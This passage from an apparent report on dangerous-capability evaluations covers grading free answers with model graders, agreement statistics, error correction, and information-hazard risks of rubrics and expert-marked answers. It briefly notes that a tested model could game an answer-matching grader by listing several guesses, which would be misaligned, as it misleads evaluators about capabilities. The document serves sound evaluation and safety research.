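The choice of expert baseline can matter as much as the choice of format. When OpenAI tested o1 on multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, all the models beat the median expert's 57%, but none beat the 80% that OpenAI set as the expert consensus baseline. These baselines are 23 points apart, about as much as most models in the WMDP table lost when scoring changed from multiple choice to cloze.

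## Whether free answers can be graded reliably

OpenAI's 43.5% score on the converted ProtocolQA questions depends on a grader deciding whether each of the model's answers is right. If two graders differ in those decisions by as much as two models' scores differ, the exam can't be used to distinguish the models.

### Three ways to grade

Having experts grade the answers is the most trusted method and the slowest. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), research assistants took about four hours to grade 48 biology answers, or five minutes an answer. The AI Security Institute typically collects five answers to each question, so grading one model's answers to a 280-question exam at that pace would take about 117 hours. Testers therefore use experts mainly to check a faster grader.

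The cheaper grader is another language model. This *model grader* can be given the question, the free answer, and either a reference answer or a rubric. The method is called *answer matching* if the grader only has to decide whether the free answer means the same as the reference answer. Alternatively, the model grader gets only the question and the free answer, and has to rely on its own knowledge.

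Suppose a model answers the tomato question with "the plants are short of calcium". A grader that has the reference answer, "too little calcium reaching the fruit", only has to judge whether the two mean the same thing, which takes no knowledge of gardening. Without the reference answer, the grader has to work out the cause of blossom-end rot itself. If it wrongly attributes the rot to a fungus, it will fail the calcium answer and pass the answer "a fungus". This is a particular worry when the model being tested is newer than the grader and may be more accurate on the subject.

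Chandak and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that grading without a reference is verification, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question. They note exceptions. If the question asked for a summer watering schedule, hundreds of schedules would do, and checking whether a given one keeps the soil moist would be easier than comparing it with a single stored schedule.

### Measuring agreement

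The simplest way to compare two graders is to count how often they agree, but this flatters them, because two graders who pass most answers will often agree by luck. Scott's π, the measure that Chandak and colleagues use, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each graded at random, using their average pass rate.

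Suppose two graders mark 100 answers. They agree that 40 are right and 45 are wrong, and they disagree about the other 15, so Pₒ is 0.85. Of their 200 verdicts, 95 are "right" (40 from each grader, plus one for each disputed answer), so their average pass rate is 0.475. By chance they would both say "right" 0.475² of the time and both say "wrong" 0.525² of the time, which makes Pₑ about 0.50. Then π = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.70.

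If the model being tested is stronger, both graders might call 80 answers right and 5 wrong, and again disagree about 15. Raw agreement is still 85%, but chance alone would produce 78%, and π drops to 0.31. Hazard exams are getting closer to this situation as models improve, so a report that gives only raw agreement may make a mediocre grader look good.

Scott's π treats all disagreements alike. With ordered grades, such as the tomato rubric's correct, partly correct and incorrect, a dispute between the top and bottom grades is worse than one between neighbours. Krippendorff's α can take this into account:

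α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two graders use each of the three grades about a third of the time and differ on 20 of 100 answers, so their raw agreement is 80%. With grades spread this evenly, the version of α for ordered grades weights a two-step difference four times as heavily as a one-step difference. α is therefore about 0.85 if all 20 differences are one step, but about 0.40 if they are all between correct and incorrect.

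As with π, an α of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Neither statistic measures whether the graders are right, since two graders who both wrongly accept "a fungus" still agree perfectly.

### How well answer matching works

To check a grader's accuracy, a tester needs questions whose correct answers are known. Chandak and colleagues began with the competition mathematics questions described earlier and compared model graders with the other ways of scoring the answers.

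| How the small model's performance was scored | Agreement with the truth (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a small Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grading without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

With the reference answer in hand, the small Qwen3, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), graded far better than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, did without it. Of the errors in multiple-choice scoring, 85% gave the tested model credit for a question it got wrong when answering freely.

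But mathematical answers are easy to compare, so the more useful test was on ordinary language. Four models wrote about 800 free answers to MMLU-Pro questions and about 800 to GPQA-Diamond questions, and two of the researchers graded them independently, using web searches and calculators. On the questions that had passed the researchers' manual check, the best model graders agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters came close. Graders without a reference answer agreed less with the humans, and multiple-choice scoring agreed less still.

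Graders without a reference answer erred mostly by being too lenient. For DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors were answers that they passed and humans failed. The researchers think such graders often accept answers that look right on the surface. In a hazard exam, this would make models look more knowledgeable than they are, which is the problem that removing the options was meant to fix.

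This is strong evidence for answer matching on short factual questions. However, the human graders weren't experts in every subject and could only compare each answer with the key. The study therefore shows that a model can apply a key as a careful person would, but it doesn't test whether the key is right. It also kept only questions with a single good answer, which excluded answers like "irregular watering" that a matcher and a gardener would grade differently.

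Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could game the grader. Under their instructions, an answer must contain everything in the reference but may contain more, and the grader is told not to assess whether the answer is correct. A model that listed several guesses, such as "a calcium shortage, a fungus or frost", might well pass. Until someone tests this, they suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only under answer matching. A rubric with a disqualifying rule would address the problem more directly.

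Two common objections to model graders, that their results can't be reproduced once a company withdraws the grading model and that they cost too much, now look weaker. Several of the good matchers are freely downloadable, and swapping one for another hardly changed the ranking of the tested models. Asking a question openly and paying for a matcher cost no more in total than asking it as multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to work through. Answer matching has become reliable only recently, however, and Chandak and colleagues found that models from 2023 did it poorly.

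### Grading against a rubric

Answers of several hundred words rarely match a single phrase, so the AI Security Institute grades them against written guidance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a procedure in which a model grader works through each answer step by step and then gives it one of the four grades on which the tomato rubric is based. An answer that is "critically misleading" counts as incorrect, even if parts of it are true. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the institute averages the grades of the repeated answers to each question.

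If the grader is unsure whether an answer is a refusal, it must record "no answer". As a result, it may wrongly record "no answer" when a model expresses concern but still supplies the information.

Experts, typically with doctorates in the subject, check the grader. For each question set, they usually grade 50 answers from any new system that is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family of models. The institute then checks reliability (how closely the grader agrees with the experts) and bias (whether it gives higher marks than they do to particular models or to people). On finished question sets, α is typically between 0.75 and 0.90.

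The fresh check matters because a grader that accurately grades a weak model's answers may fail on a strong model's, whose mistakes are harder to spot. But fifty answers is a small sample. If the grader agrees with the experts on 45 of them, its true rate of agreement could be about 8 percentage points higher or lower than 90%.

Better instructions and worked examples improved the institute's grader most. Having it grade each answer five times and taking the most common grade helped less, and going beyond ten repeats added little. The institute did not find that its graders favoured their own answers, and it has since developed a more formal way to check. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical model that explains each score by who graded the answer, who wrote it and how long it was. Testers can use it to see whether a model grader is stricter than people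 overall, or lenient only towards long answers, and can still compare the tested models using the same data.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

Instructions matter a lot, and Dev and colleagues tested whether more elaborate ones help more. They used five models as graders and four sets of answers that people had already scored: school essays, responses to harmful requests, written biology answers, and records of AI agents using biological software. They measured error as the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, as a share of the scale. With an error of 10% on a 20-point scale, the grader is 2 points off on average.

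The simplest method gave the grader the whole rubric in one prompt. In the second, a model first rewrote the rubric in more detail. The third gave the grader each rubric item separately and added up the results. The fourth split broad criteria into a tree of smaller, weighted ones, and the fifth used software to search for better wording by trial and error on invented examples.

The single prompt did best overall. On the agent records, it cut error by 9 percentage points compared with GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model. On the responses to harmful requests, it cut error by 21 to 25 points compared with Prometheus, a specialised grader built on an older model. Both are weak graders, so these figures show that a good general model with a plain rubric beats them, but not how close it comes to an expert.

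Rewriting the rubric could make grading much worse. On the responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 10% with the original rubric and 44% with the rewritten one. Dev and colleagues suggest that the extra detail adds noise. The automatic search for better wording probably failed because the invented examples didn't resemble real answers.

The biology answers are the closest to those a hazard exam would produce. Three biologists with doctorates had scored all 48 answers using rubrics of 1 to 22 items, and Dev and colleagues treated the average of the three scores as the correct score.

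| Grader | Error with the whole rubric at once | Error with one item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| Three non-experts | 18.7% | – |

The smaller models seem to handle a long rubric poorly and do better with one item at a time, though with 48 answers most of these differences could be chance. GPT-4.1 had a smaller error than the non-experts, who were research assistants with at most an introductory course in biology. But the gap was only 1.5 points and no longer statistically significant after Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders. A cautious reading is that GPT-4.1 was at least as good as a non-expert with the same rubric, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

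It is less clear whether the grader was as good as an expert. In an earlier RAND report, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that their model grader seemed to match experts in scoring laboratory instructions, but they called this preliminary and asked for a more rigorous study. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* is more rigorous, but all of its biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and now very old model. By Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's reasoning, a grader validated on those answers would need a new check before anyone used it on a current model.

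### Why hazardous answers are harder to grade

Few people are qualified to grade answers about weapons-relevant biology, and they have other work, so the studies that compare model graders with experts in this field are small. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Beijing university's test of dangerous capabilities, is one of the few to make this comparison on answers to openly dual-use questions. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety each scored 50 free answers from 0 to 100 for how usable the content was, without knowing which model had written which answer.

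Three specialists graded the same 50 answers and agreed well, with an α of 0.82, but one was consistently stricter. Their average scores were 46, 44 and 36, so with a threshold for concern of 40, two would have placed the average answer above it and one below. The model grader, GPT-4o mini, gave the answers an average of 60, about 18 points higher than the specialists did. It ranked them in a broadly similar order to the specialists, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical order.

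An 18-point error could reorder the models if it varied even modestly between them, because the average scores of the twelve models in the study spanned less than 9 points. A uniform error would matter little for comparing them, but there is some sign that the error varies by model family. Compared with the average of five graders from other companies, GPT-4o mini scored answers from OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points higher, and answers from other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. The five graders also ranked the answers differently from GPT-4o mini, with correlations of only 0.42 to 0.58. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank models and not to measure absolute risk, but these figures also cast some doubt on the ranking of models with similar scores.

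Neither the AI Security Institute nor Chandak and colleagues found that graders favoured answers from models like themselves. The results probably differ partly because grading against a specific answer key leaves less room for preference than judging how usable an answer is. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and a current one might do better.

Results from other fields suggest that reliability depends heavily on the type of question. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, a security expert and three model graders agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted κ of 0.94. (Cohen's κ is closely related to Scott's π, and the weighted version, like α, penalises large differences more.) Scores for 98% of the checkpoints were within one point, and the models were slightly stricter than the expert. Whoever stages a break-in knows what the intruder did,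 so such questions probably have more definite answers than questions about biology. Free answers about cybersecurity may therefore be easier to grade, although the *SecRespond* result rests on one expert.

Where the answers are less definite, even experts disagree. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, two experts judging whether a response contained each rubric item agreed with a κ of only 0.59. The better model graders agreed with the experts at about 0.60. So a model can grade as well as a second expert without being very reliable, and we can't expect it to agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other.

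Model graders may also side with the majority of experts when the dissenter is right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares 26 model graders with three examiners on 15 Thai law essays. Where the examiners disagreed, more capable models tended to move further from the minority view. So few essays provide only weak evidence, but in a hazard exam the lone expert may be the only one who has tried the technique and knows where it goes wrong. Testers would benefit from keeping each expert's grade and reasons as well as the average.

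### When the grader refuses

A model grader may also refuse to read the answers. Lee and colleagues had this problem when they used models to check how AI agents had operated two biological programs, one that designs proteins and one that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity. For each rubric item, they altered one record of an agent's work so that it should pass and another so that it should fail, and a biologist reviewed the results. They then tried 14 models as graders.

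GPT-5 was the best or joint best single grader on both tasks with the protein program, but it refused to grade either task with the virus program. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused one of those two tasks. The team therefore had to choose from weaker graders for the most sensitive material. Laboratories can probably avoid this by grading with versions of their own models that have fewer safeguards, but outside testers often can't.

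Lee and colleagues combined graders into juries of three that decided by majority vote. The best juries were right on 94% and 89% of the altered records for the protein program, but on only 69% and 75% of those for the virus program, where random guessing would be right on half. These figures are probably too high, because fourteen models can form 364 juries and, with only 16 or 18 records per task, the best of them will score well partly by luck. The juries that the team chose for consistency had accuracies ranging from 62.5% to 89%.

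That test also showed that a grader can be consistent without being accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same verdict ten times out of ten on each of the 16 records in one task, but was right on only 10 of them. Random guessing would do at least that well almost a quarter of the time. Agreement between jurors was no better a guide to accuracy. A jury with an α of 0.08 was right on 11 of 16 records, and one with an α of 0.61 was right on 10 of 16. These graders were reading long records of an agent's work, which is harder than marking a short answer, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to converted questions, though the refusals may well carry over.

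### No laboratory to settle the matter

A gardener who doubts the tomato answer can water evenly for a month and look at the fruit, but testing a hazardous answer would mean doing the dangerous work. Lee and colleagues stress that they did no laboratory experiments, and they didn't assess whether the proteins their agents designed would function. Researchers in this field therefore compare a model grader with expert opinion. If three experts have read the same mistaken paper, they will agree on the wrong answer, and a well-calibrated grader will agree with them.

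Testers can partly address this problem by checking the grader on harmless procedures that somebody has carried out. If the grader can't tell instructions that worked from instructions that failed, testers have little reason to trust it on instructions that nobody is allowed to try.

Such a check would be most useful for catching small, fatal errors. Suppose a model writes a twenty-step plan for preventing blossom-end rot in which nineteen steps are sound and one says to water once a month. The plan would score 95% on a rubric that gives one point per step, but the gardener would still lose the crop. The lost 5% is smaller than the 12% error that GPT-4.1 typically made when grading RAND's biology answers, so grading error could easily hide it. Persaud and colleagues list the order of steps among the things that are difficult to capture in a rubric, and a plan that includes every step but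 reverses two can fail just as completely.

The AI Security Institute has two defences against giving high scores to answers with a fatal error, its rule on critically misleading answers and the strict levels in its long-form tasks. Both depend on someone having foreseen which mistakes are fatal. They can also produce scores that are too low, because a user who follows a bad step may notice and ask the model what went wrong. A plan that is 95% correct but has one fatal error should therefore score below 95%, but possibly well above zero.

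### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

A tester can correct the total score with simple arithmetic if they know the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of right answers it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers it fails.

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a model that really gets 40 of 100 questions right. The grader passes 36 of the 40 right answers. It also passes 5% of the 60 wrong ones, which is 3. The observed score is 39%. To get back from the observed score to the true one, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula:

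true score = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.39 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.85 = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for model graders.

The correction is only one point because the grader's seven errors nearly cancel, with four in one direction and three in the other. They wouldn't cancel if the tested model were weaker or stronger. If the true score were 10%, the same grader would report 13.5%, and if it were 80%, 73%. The grader overstates the score of any model that knows less than a third of the answers and understates the score of any that knows more. For a hazard exam, the opposite error would be better, because the models that know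 the most matter most.

In practice, the two rates are estimated from a small number of expert grades, which makes the corrected score uncertain. Suppose experts grade 50 answers and find 20 right, and the grader had passed 18 of those 20. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the true value could plausibly be between 70% and 97%. Even if the specificity were known exactly, the corrected score could be between 37% and 52%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives an extreme case from another field. One specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected figures as their main result.

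A poor grader makes the corrected score less reliable, because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and a small divisor magnifies every error. If the grader does no better than a coin flip, the divisor is zero and the formula can't be used. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative that starts from the experts' own grades. Suppose the experts pass 44% of the answers they check, while the grader passes 40% of those answers and 39% of the whole exam. In the simplest version, the tester subtracts the 1-point difference between the grader's two figures from the experts' 44%, which gives 43%.

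Both methods can go wrong if testers use expert grades of a different model's answers. The formula assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to comparisons of peer reviews, reports a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, measured on sets of comments that included AI reviews. The researchers then applied those rates to pairs of human reviews, and acknowledge that they hadn't tested whether the rates carry over. In *FUSE*, GPT-4o mini graded GPT models generously, which is a reason to doubt that error rates always carry over. This is another reason why it is sensible for the AI Security Institute to have experts grade 50 new answers from each new system.

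Testers learn less about specificity from those 50 answers as models improve. If a model gets 90% of an exam right, a random 50 will contain only about five wrong answers, too few to estimate how often the grader accepts a wrong one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends narrowing the margin of error by choosing the mix of answers that experts grade. Testers can also write wrong answers on purpose, much as Lee and colleagues altered their records, though a grader may catch a planted mistake more easily than a strong model's genuine one.

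## The risk in writing open questions and their answer keys

Each check of a model grader produces another batch of answers that an expert has marked right or wrong. These marked answers can serve as a reference, so those from an exam on weapons-relevant knowledge might help the people the testers are worried about.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) named the general problem an *information hazard*, which is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition deliberately excludes harm from false information. An answer key to questions about weapons-relevant knowledge is a clear case, since testers pay experts to make sure it is true.

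Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. Specific details, such as a blueprint, are a *data hazard*. A general idea can be an *idea hazard* even without details, because a capable person may work out the rest. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, so pointing out the most effective ones saves them a long search. Exam writers do something similar when they search a whole science for the points that would matter most to an attacker.

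### What a conversion adds to the written record

Suppose that blossom-end rot were a dangerous subject. The table lists what a tester's files might contain by the end of a careful conversion.

| Document | Tomato version | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option item and key | Calcium is right; the virus, sunburn and frost are wrong | One fact |
| More specific stem | Asks which substance is short and what growing condition causes the shortage | That the cause is a shortage, and that growing conditions matter |
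| Rubric | Accepts uneven watering, dry soil or damaged roots; fails answers that blame a fungus | All the causes the experts accept, and a mistake to avoid |
| Model answers | Hundreds of explanations, good and bad | Details and advice that the rubric leaves out |
| Expert marks | Shows which explanations are right | Which advice to trust |

The stem is usually the least revealing part of a test item, but a full set of stems can reveal more than any single one. If testers follow Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's advice and tie each question to a specific risk and user, someone who read the whole exam could infer which attackers the testers fear and where they expect those attackers to get stuck. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends sharing fully specified threat models only within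 trusted networks.

A rubric lists alternative answers and errors as well as the correct answer. SecureBio grades its open-ended World Class Bio test against lists of what an answer must and must not include. The list of what an answer must not include may be more useful to an attacker, because scientific papers mostly describe what worked and leave out failed attempts.

The tested models' answers add far more text. The AI Security Institute usually collects five answers per question, each 100 to 400 words long, so a 280-question exam produces 140,000 to 560,000 words for each model. Much of this text may be no more harmful than what the public could get by asking the same model. But testers often work with safeguards switched off, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5, so their files can contain answers that the released product would refuse to give.

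Expert marks make these answers much more valuable. A novice with a freely downloadable model can already generate a thousand answers to a question, but can't tell which are correct. An expert's marks show which are, and that judgement is hard to get elsewhere. The institute usually has experts grade 50 answers per new system, so after ten systems it would hold 500 graded answers for a single question set. It also collects answers from people, including some experts, for comparison.

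Marked answers and rubrics could also help someone train a model. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) considers the possibility that an attacker who used an exam to train a model on a sensitive subject would gain something more useful than the exam's answers. Partial credit would make such training easier because it rewards a model for getting closer to the right answer.

### A multiple-choice key also gives the answer

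One objection is that multiple-choice exams already reveal their answers. WMDP's public questions come with a key, so anyone can join a stem to its correct option to make a true sentence. A tester who deletes the options and keeps the correct one as a reference answer adds no new information, and neither does cloze scoring. Multiple-choice items also record some mistakes, particularly when the wrong options come from errors people make.

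The objection is right for light conversions like these, but it is much weaker when the tester writes a rubric, because the rubric contains information that the original key didn't. The six-word tomato key, for example, doesn't include watering, the part a gardener can act on.

The objection also leaves out the risk from models' answers. Marked answers to a multiple-choice exam reveal no more than the answer key, however many there are, because they are only letters. In an open-ended exam, each answer is a new piece of writing, and an expert's mark adds previously unrecorded information about it. Most of the added risk therefore comes from running and checking the exam, after the questions have been written.

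### What test makers publish and withhold

Li and colleagues describe the most detailed screening procedure. After writing their proxy questions, they asked experts to flag any that seemed sensitive, based on each expert's own view of the risks, and immediately removed every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Finally, the team worked with outside lawyers to assess whether publication would comply with US export controls, including the rules on arms.

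The 122 biology questions they withheld are about 9% of the 1,395 they would otherwise have had. They also limited their coverage of whole topics. For example, the only information they included about releasing pandemic pathogens was in their questions on historical cases.

This screening covered only the original questions and their four short options, not rubrics that other people might write for them later. A team that converts WMDP's questions can rely on the original screening if it reuses the correct options as reference answers, but it should repeat the expert check if it writes anything longer.

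SecureBio leaves overtly hazardous subjects out of its virology test, but its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers more hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results on both tests without printing any questions. SecureBio also redacts what models write. When it published part of GPT-5.5's reply to a question about protein design, it replaced the harmful objective and the correct answers with descriptions in brackets.

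At RAND, Lee and colleagues published the prompts for their questions about biological software with the biological task left blank, but withheld the full questions. They took the 53 answer options from the private version of an index that assesses the risks of such software. Each correct answer is only the name of a program, often one anybody can download, but a key that matched programs to harmful purposes would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, even if it contained no secret.

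The AI Security Institute keeps its exams private. It published the instructions for its grading model but redacted the two worked examples. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give no reason for the redaction.

### Secrecy against misuse and secrecy against memorisation

Testers also keep questions secret so that future models won't have seen them in training. Lee and colleagues say they withheld their questions for this reason, to keep the test reliable and valid for future use, though they published the rubrics for their separate tasks on operating two programs. Li and colleagues, by contrast, withheld questions because of their content.

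An exam may be kept secret to keep it out of training data or to prevent misuse, and the two purposes call for different precautions. For the first, a tester could put the exam online in an encrypted file and print the password beside the link. Programs that collect text for training would probably skip the file, but anyone interested could open it, so this would do nothing to prevent misuse.

The reasons for keeping an exam secret also last for different lengths of time. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, testers have little reason to protect the exam's validity, and they may want to publish it so that others can study it. Its answers could still be dangerous. A team that had considered only memorisation might then release its rubrics and marked answers without asking experts to screen them. It would be safer for testers to record their reasons for secrecy when they write the exam.

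Publishing a key can also cause both problems at once. If the rubric gets into training data, the next model may score higher because it has learned the answers from the rubric, and it will then have the knowledge the exam was meant to detect.

### Harmless substitutes

The safest way to avoid writing down a dangerous answer is to ask about something else, but a question similar enough to test the same knowledge can also reveal it. Suppose the cause of blossom-end rot in tomatoes were secret. A tester could ask about peppers, which get the same rot for the same reason. A model that explained the rot in peppers correctly would almost certainly understand it in tomatoes, but so would anyone who read the answer key. A question about greenfly on roses would reveal nothing about tomatoes, but a good answer would be little evidence of whether the model understood blossom-end rot.

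A substitute closer to the real subject measures more of the relevant knowledge but also reveals more of it. Li and colleagues' comparison with their withheld questions suggests that a useful compromise exists, although the comparison used multiple-choice questions and one small model. Nobody seems to have published a similar check for open questions with rubrics.

Harmless substitute questions can mislead testers when a developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were trained on little material about biological threats but plenty of ordinary text. If such a model answered a harmless question about general laboratory technique well, a tester might wrongly conclude that it could also help with the hazardous version. That inference would be safer for a model trained on unfiltered data.

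Substitution works better for testing long procedures than single facts. The institute's petunia task still requires a complete plan with the right components in the right order, so it tests planning without producing a dangerous document. It can't test whether a model knows the particular facts that make a dangerous plan work.

### Short answers and hidden keys

A tester can also ask for less, such as the name of a missing ingredient instead of a complete set of instructions. The shorter answer is less useful to an attacker and easier to grade, but the question doesn't test planning.

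Short answers let testers publish an exam without publishing its key. Bricman's method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back into the original. Websites store passwords this way. Experts write questions and hash their answers. An auditor then sends the questions to other experts, who answer them and hash the results. The auditor can compare the hashes without seeing the answers. If enough experts responded to a question and their hashes agree, the auditor publishes it with the hashed answer. Developers can then hash their model's answers and look for matches.

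However, a small change in wording produces a completely different hash. "Calcium deficiency" and "too little calcium" wouldn't match, so the method works only for questions with one standard answer, such as the accepted name of a chemical. It also can't give partial credit or use a rubric. Similar but less strict limits made many questions unsuitable for answer matching.

The answers also have to be hard to guess. Bricman suggests making each hash slow enough that one core of an ordinary processor computes about one a minute. Plants need about 17 nutrients, so anyone could find the hidden tomato answer in about 17 minutes by trying them all. Trying the four original options would take only about four minutes, so the method doesn't work for multiple choice. Even a language model that usually gets the answer wrong could speed up the search by suggesting the most likely candidates.

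The questions remain readable, so they can still direct attention to dangerous subjects, and visibly hiding the answers may make people more curious, as Bostrom also notes about clumsy secrecy. Bricman proposes mixing in many unimportant questions, but this makes the scores less informative. If only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% overall while missing all of them, or 10% while getting every one right, though both results are unlikely.

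### Restricting access

Most testers rely on limiting who can see the material. The Frontier Model Forum proposes three levels of access. Developers would publish general methods, overall scores and one example question with the hazardous parts removed. They would share detailed methods with trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers. They would give private datasets only to those who need them for a decision, such as the model's developer, its evaluators or national security bodies. The Forum's brief doesn't discuss rubrics or marked answers separately, but they fit best in this last level.

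*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports testing in two stages, which would limit how often sensitive material is used. Testers would start with a cheap public exam and bring in experts for closed testing, which can use sensitive details, only if a model scored high. Few models now score low, so nearly all would go on to the closed stage.

Storing rubrics and answers separately would limit what a thief could get from one break-in, but it wouldn't protect the exam during grading. The institute's template puts the question, the guidance and the answer into a single prompt, so whoever runs the grading model handles all three. If that model belongs to an outside company, the company may receive them too. Testers could reduce this risk by running a downloadable grader on their own computers. Answer matching makes this more practical because small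 models do it well.

Deleting the model answers after grading would offer stronger protection, but then nobody could recheck a disputed mark or test a new grader on old answers. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the expert-marked sample under tight control and delete the thousands of answers that only a machine has graded.

### Publishing only the totals

If testers publish only scores, little can leak, but outsiders can't tell a good exam from a bad one. They wouldn't discover that everyone who answered "irregular watering" had been marked wrong under the tomato key. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They accept that changes such as OpenAI's conversion of ProtocolQA can improve a test, but point out that outsiders can't follow them without good documentation.

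Much of that documentation is harmless. The standard has 28 criteria, including the number of questions, how the testers wrote and checked the grading criteria, which model did the grading and whether anyone compared it with human graders. None of this requires disclosing a real answer. The standard also calls for one example question and answer, but allows testers to black out the sensitive parts. In their own illustration, McCaslin and colleagues remove the steps of the answer but keep the number of steps, their approximate length and the difficulty of the question, so a reader can judge how demanding the task is without learning how to do it.

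When details must stay private, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the public report. This is probably the best available way to have those details checked, though readers have to trust the independent body, and qualified reviewers are in short supply.

Open questions make this trade-off harder because they give outsiders more reason to inspect the grading, but also produce grading material that is riskier to share. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, so that others can examine the claim. Scores usually fall when the options are removed, so developers are more likely to be able to make that claim with open questions.

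### How large is the added risk?

Some people think an answer key adds little to what is already published. Li and colleagues judged that the subjects in their public biology questions were unlikely to create significant extra risk, and that a low-skilled person could find much of the knowledge about building biological agents through ordinary online sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* reports that OpenAI also described biohazard information as "relatively easy" to find on the internet without AI.

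Bricman takes the opposite view, arguing that publishing the questions and correct answers to a bioterrorism exam would create a "compendium" on the subject, in effect an FAQ with reliable answers. Even if every fact in it were already public, it would save an attacker the work of finding the facts, choosing between them and checking them.

There is little direct evidence for either view. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), biology experts and students tried to answer questions about creating a biological threat. GPT-4 improved their accuracy mildly at most, and the improvement was too small to be conclusive. This gives some support to the view that extra information adds little. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and its users had to judge whether its answers were correct, which they wouldn't have had to do with an answer key.

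Bricman cites a captured remark in which a terrorist group said it had turned to biological weapons only after its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple the weapons were to produce. The remark is good evidence that attention hazards are real, but it concerns a broad idea and doesn't show how much a detailed rubric would add for someone who already had that idea.

The argument that an answer key can be published because its answers are already public also gets weaker as exams improve. It works well for textbook facts, which make up a good deal of WMDP, but it is harder to defend when even experts can't find the answers online. Testers now look for questions that a simple web search can't answer, and expert virologists did poorly on SecureBio's test even with the internet.

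If an attacker can download a model that answers half of a difficult exam correctly, the answers become less scarce, but the attacker still needs to know which half to trust. Expert marks provide that information, so they become more valuable as models improve. It therefore seems reasonable to worry little about short reference answers to questions that are already public, and to treat expert-marked procedures as sensitive even when each step has been published.

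Researchers could measure part of this risk safely. They could give three groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task and internet access. The second group would also get a rubric, and the third would get the rubric and a set of expert-marked answers. If the third group did no better than the first, testers could justify publishing much more than they do now.
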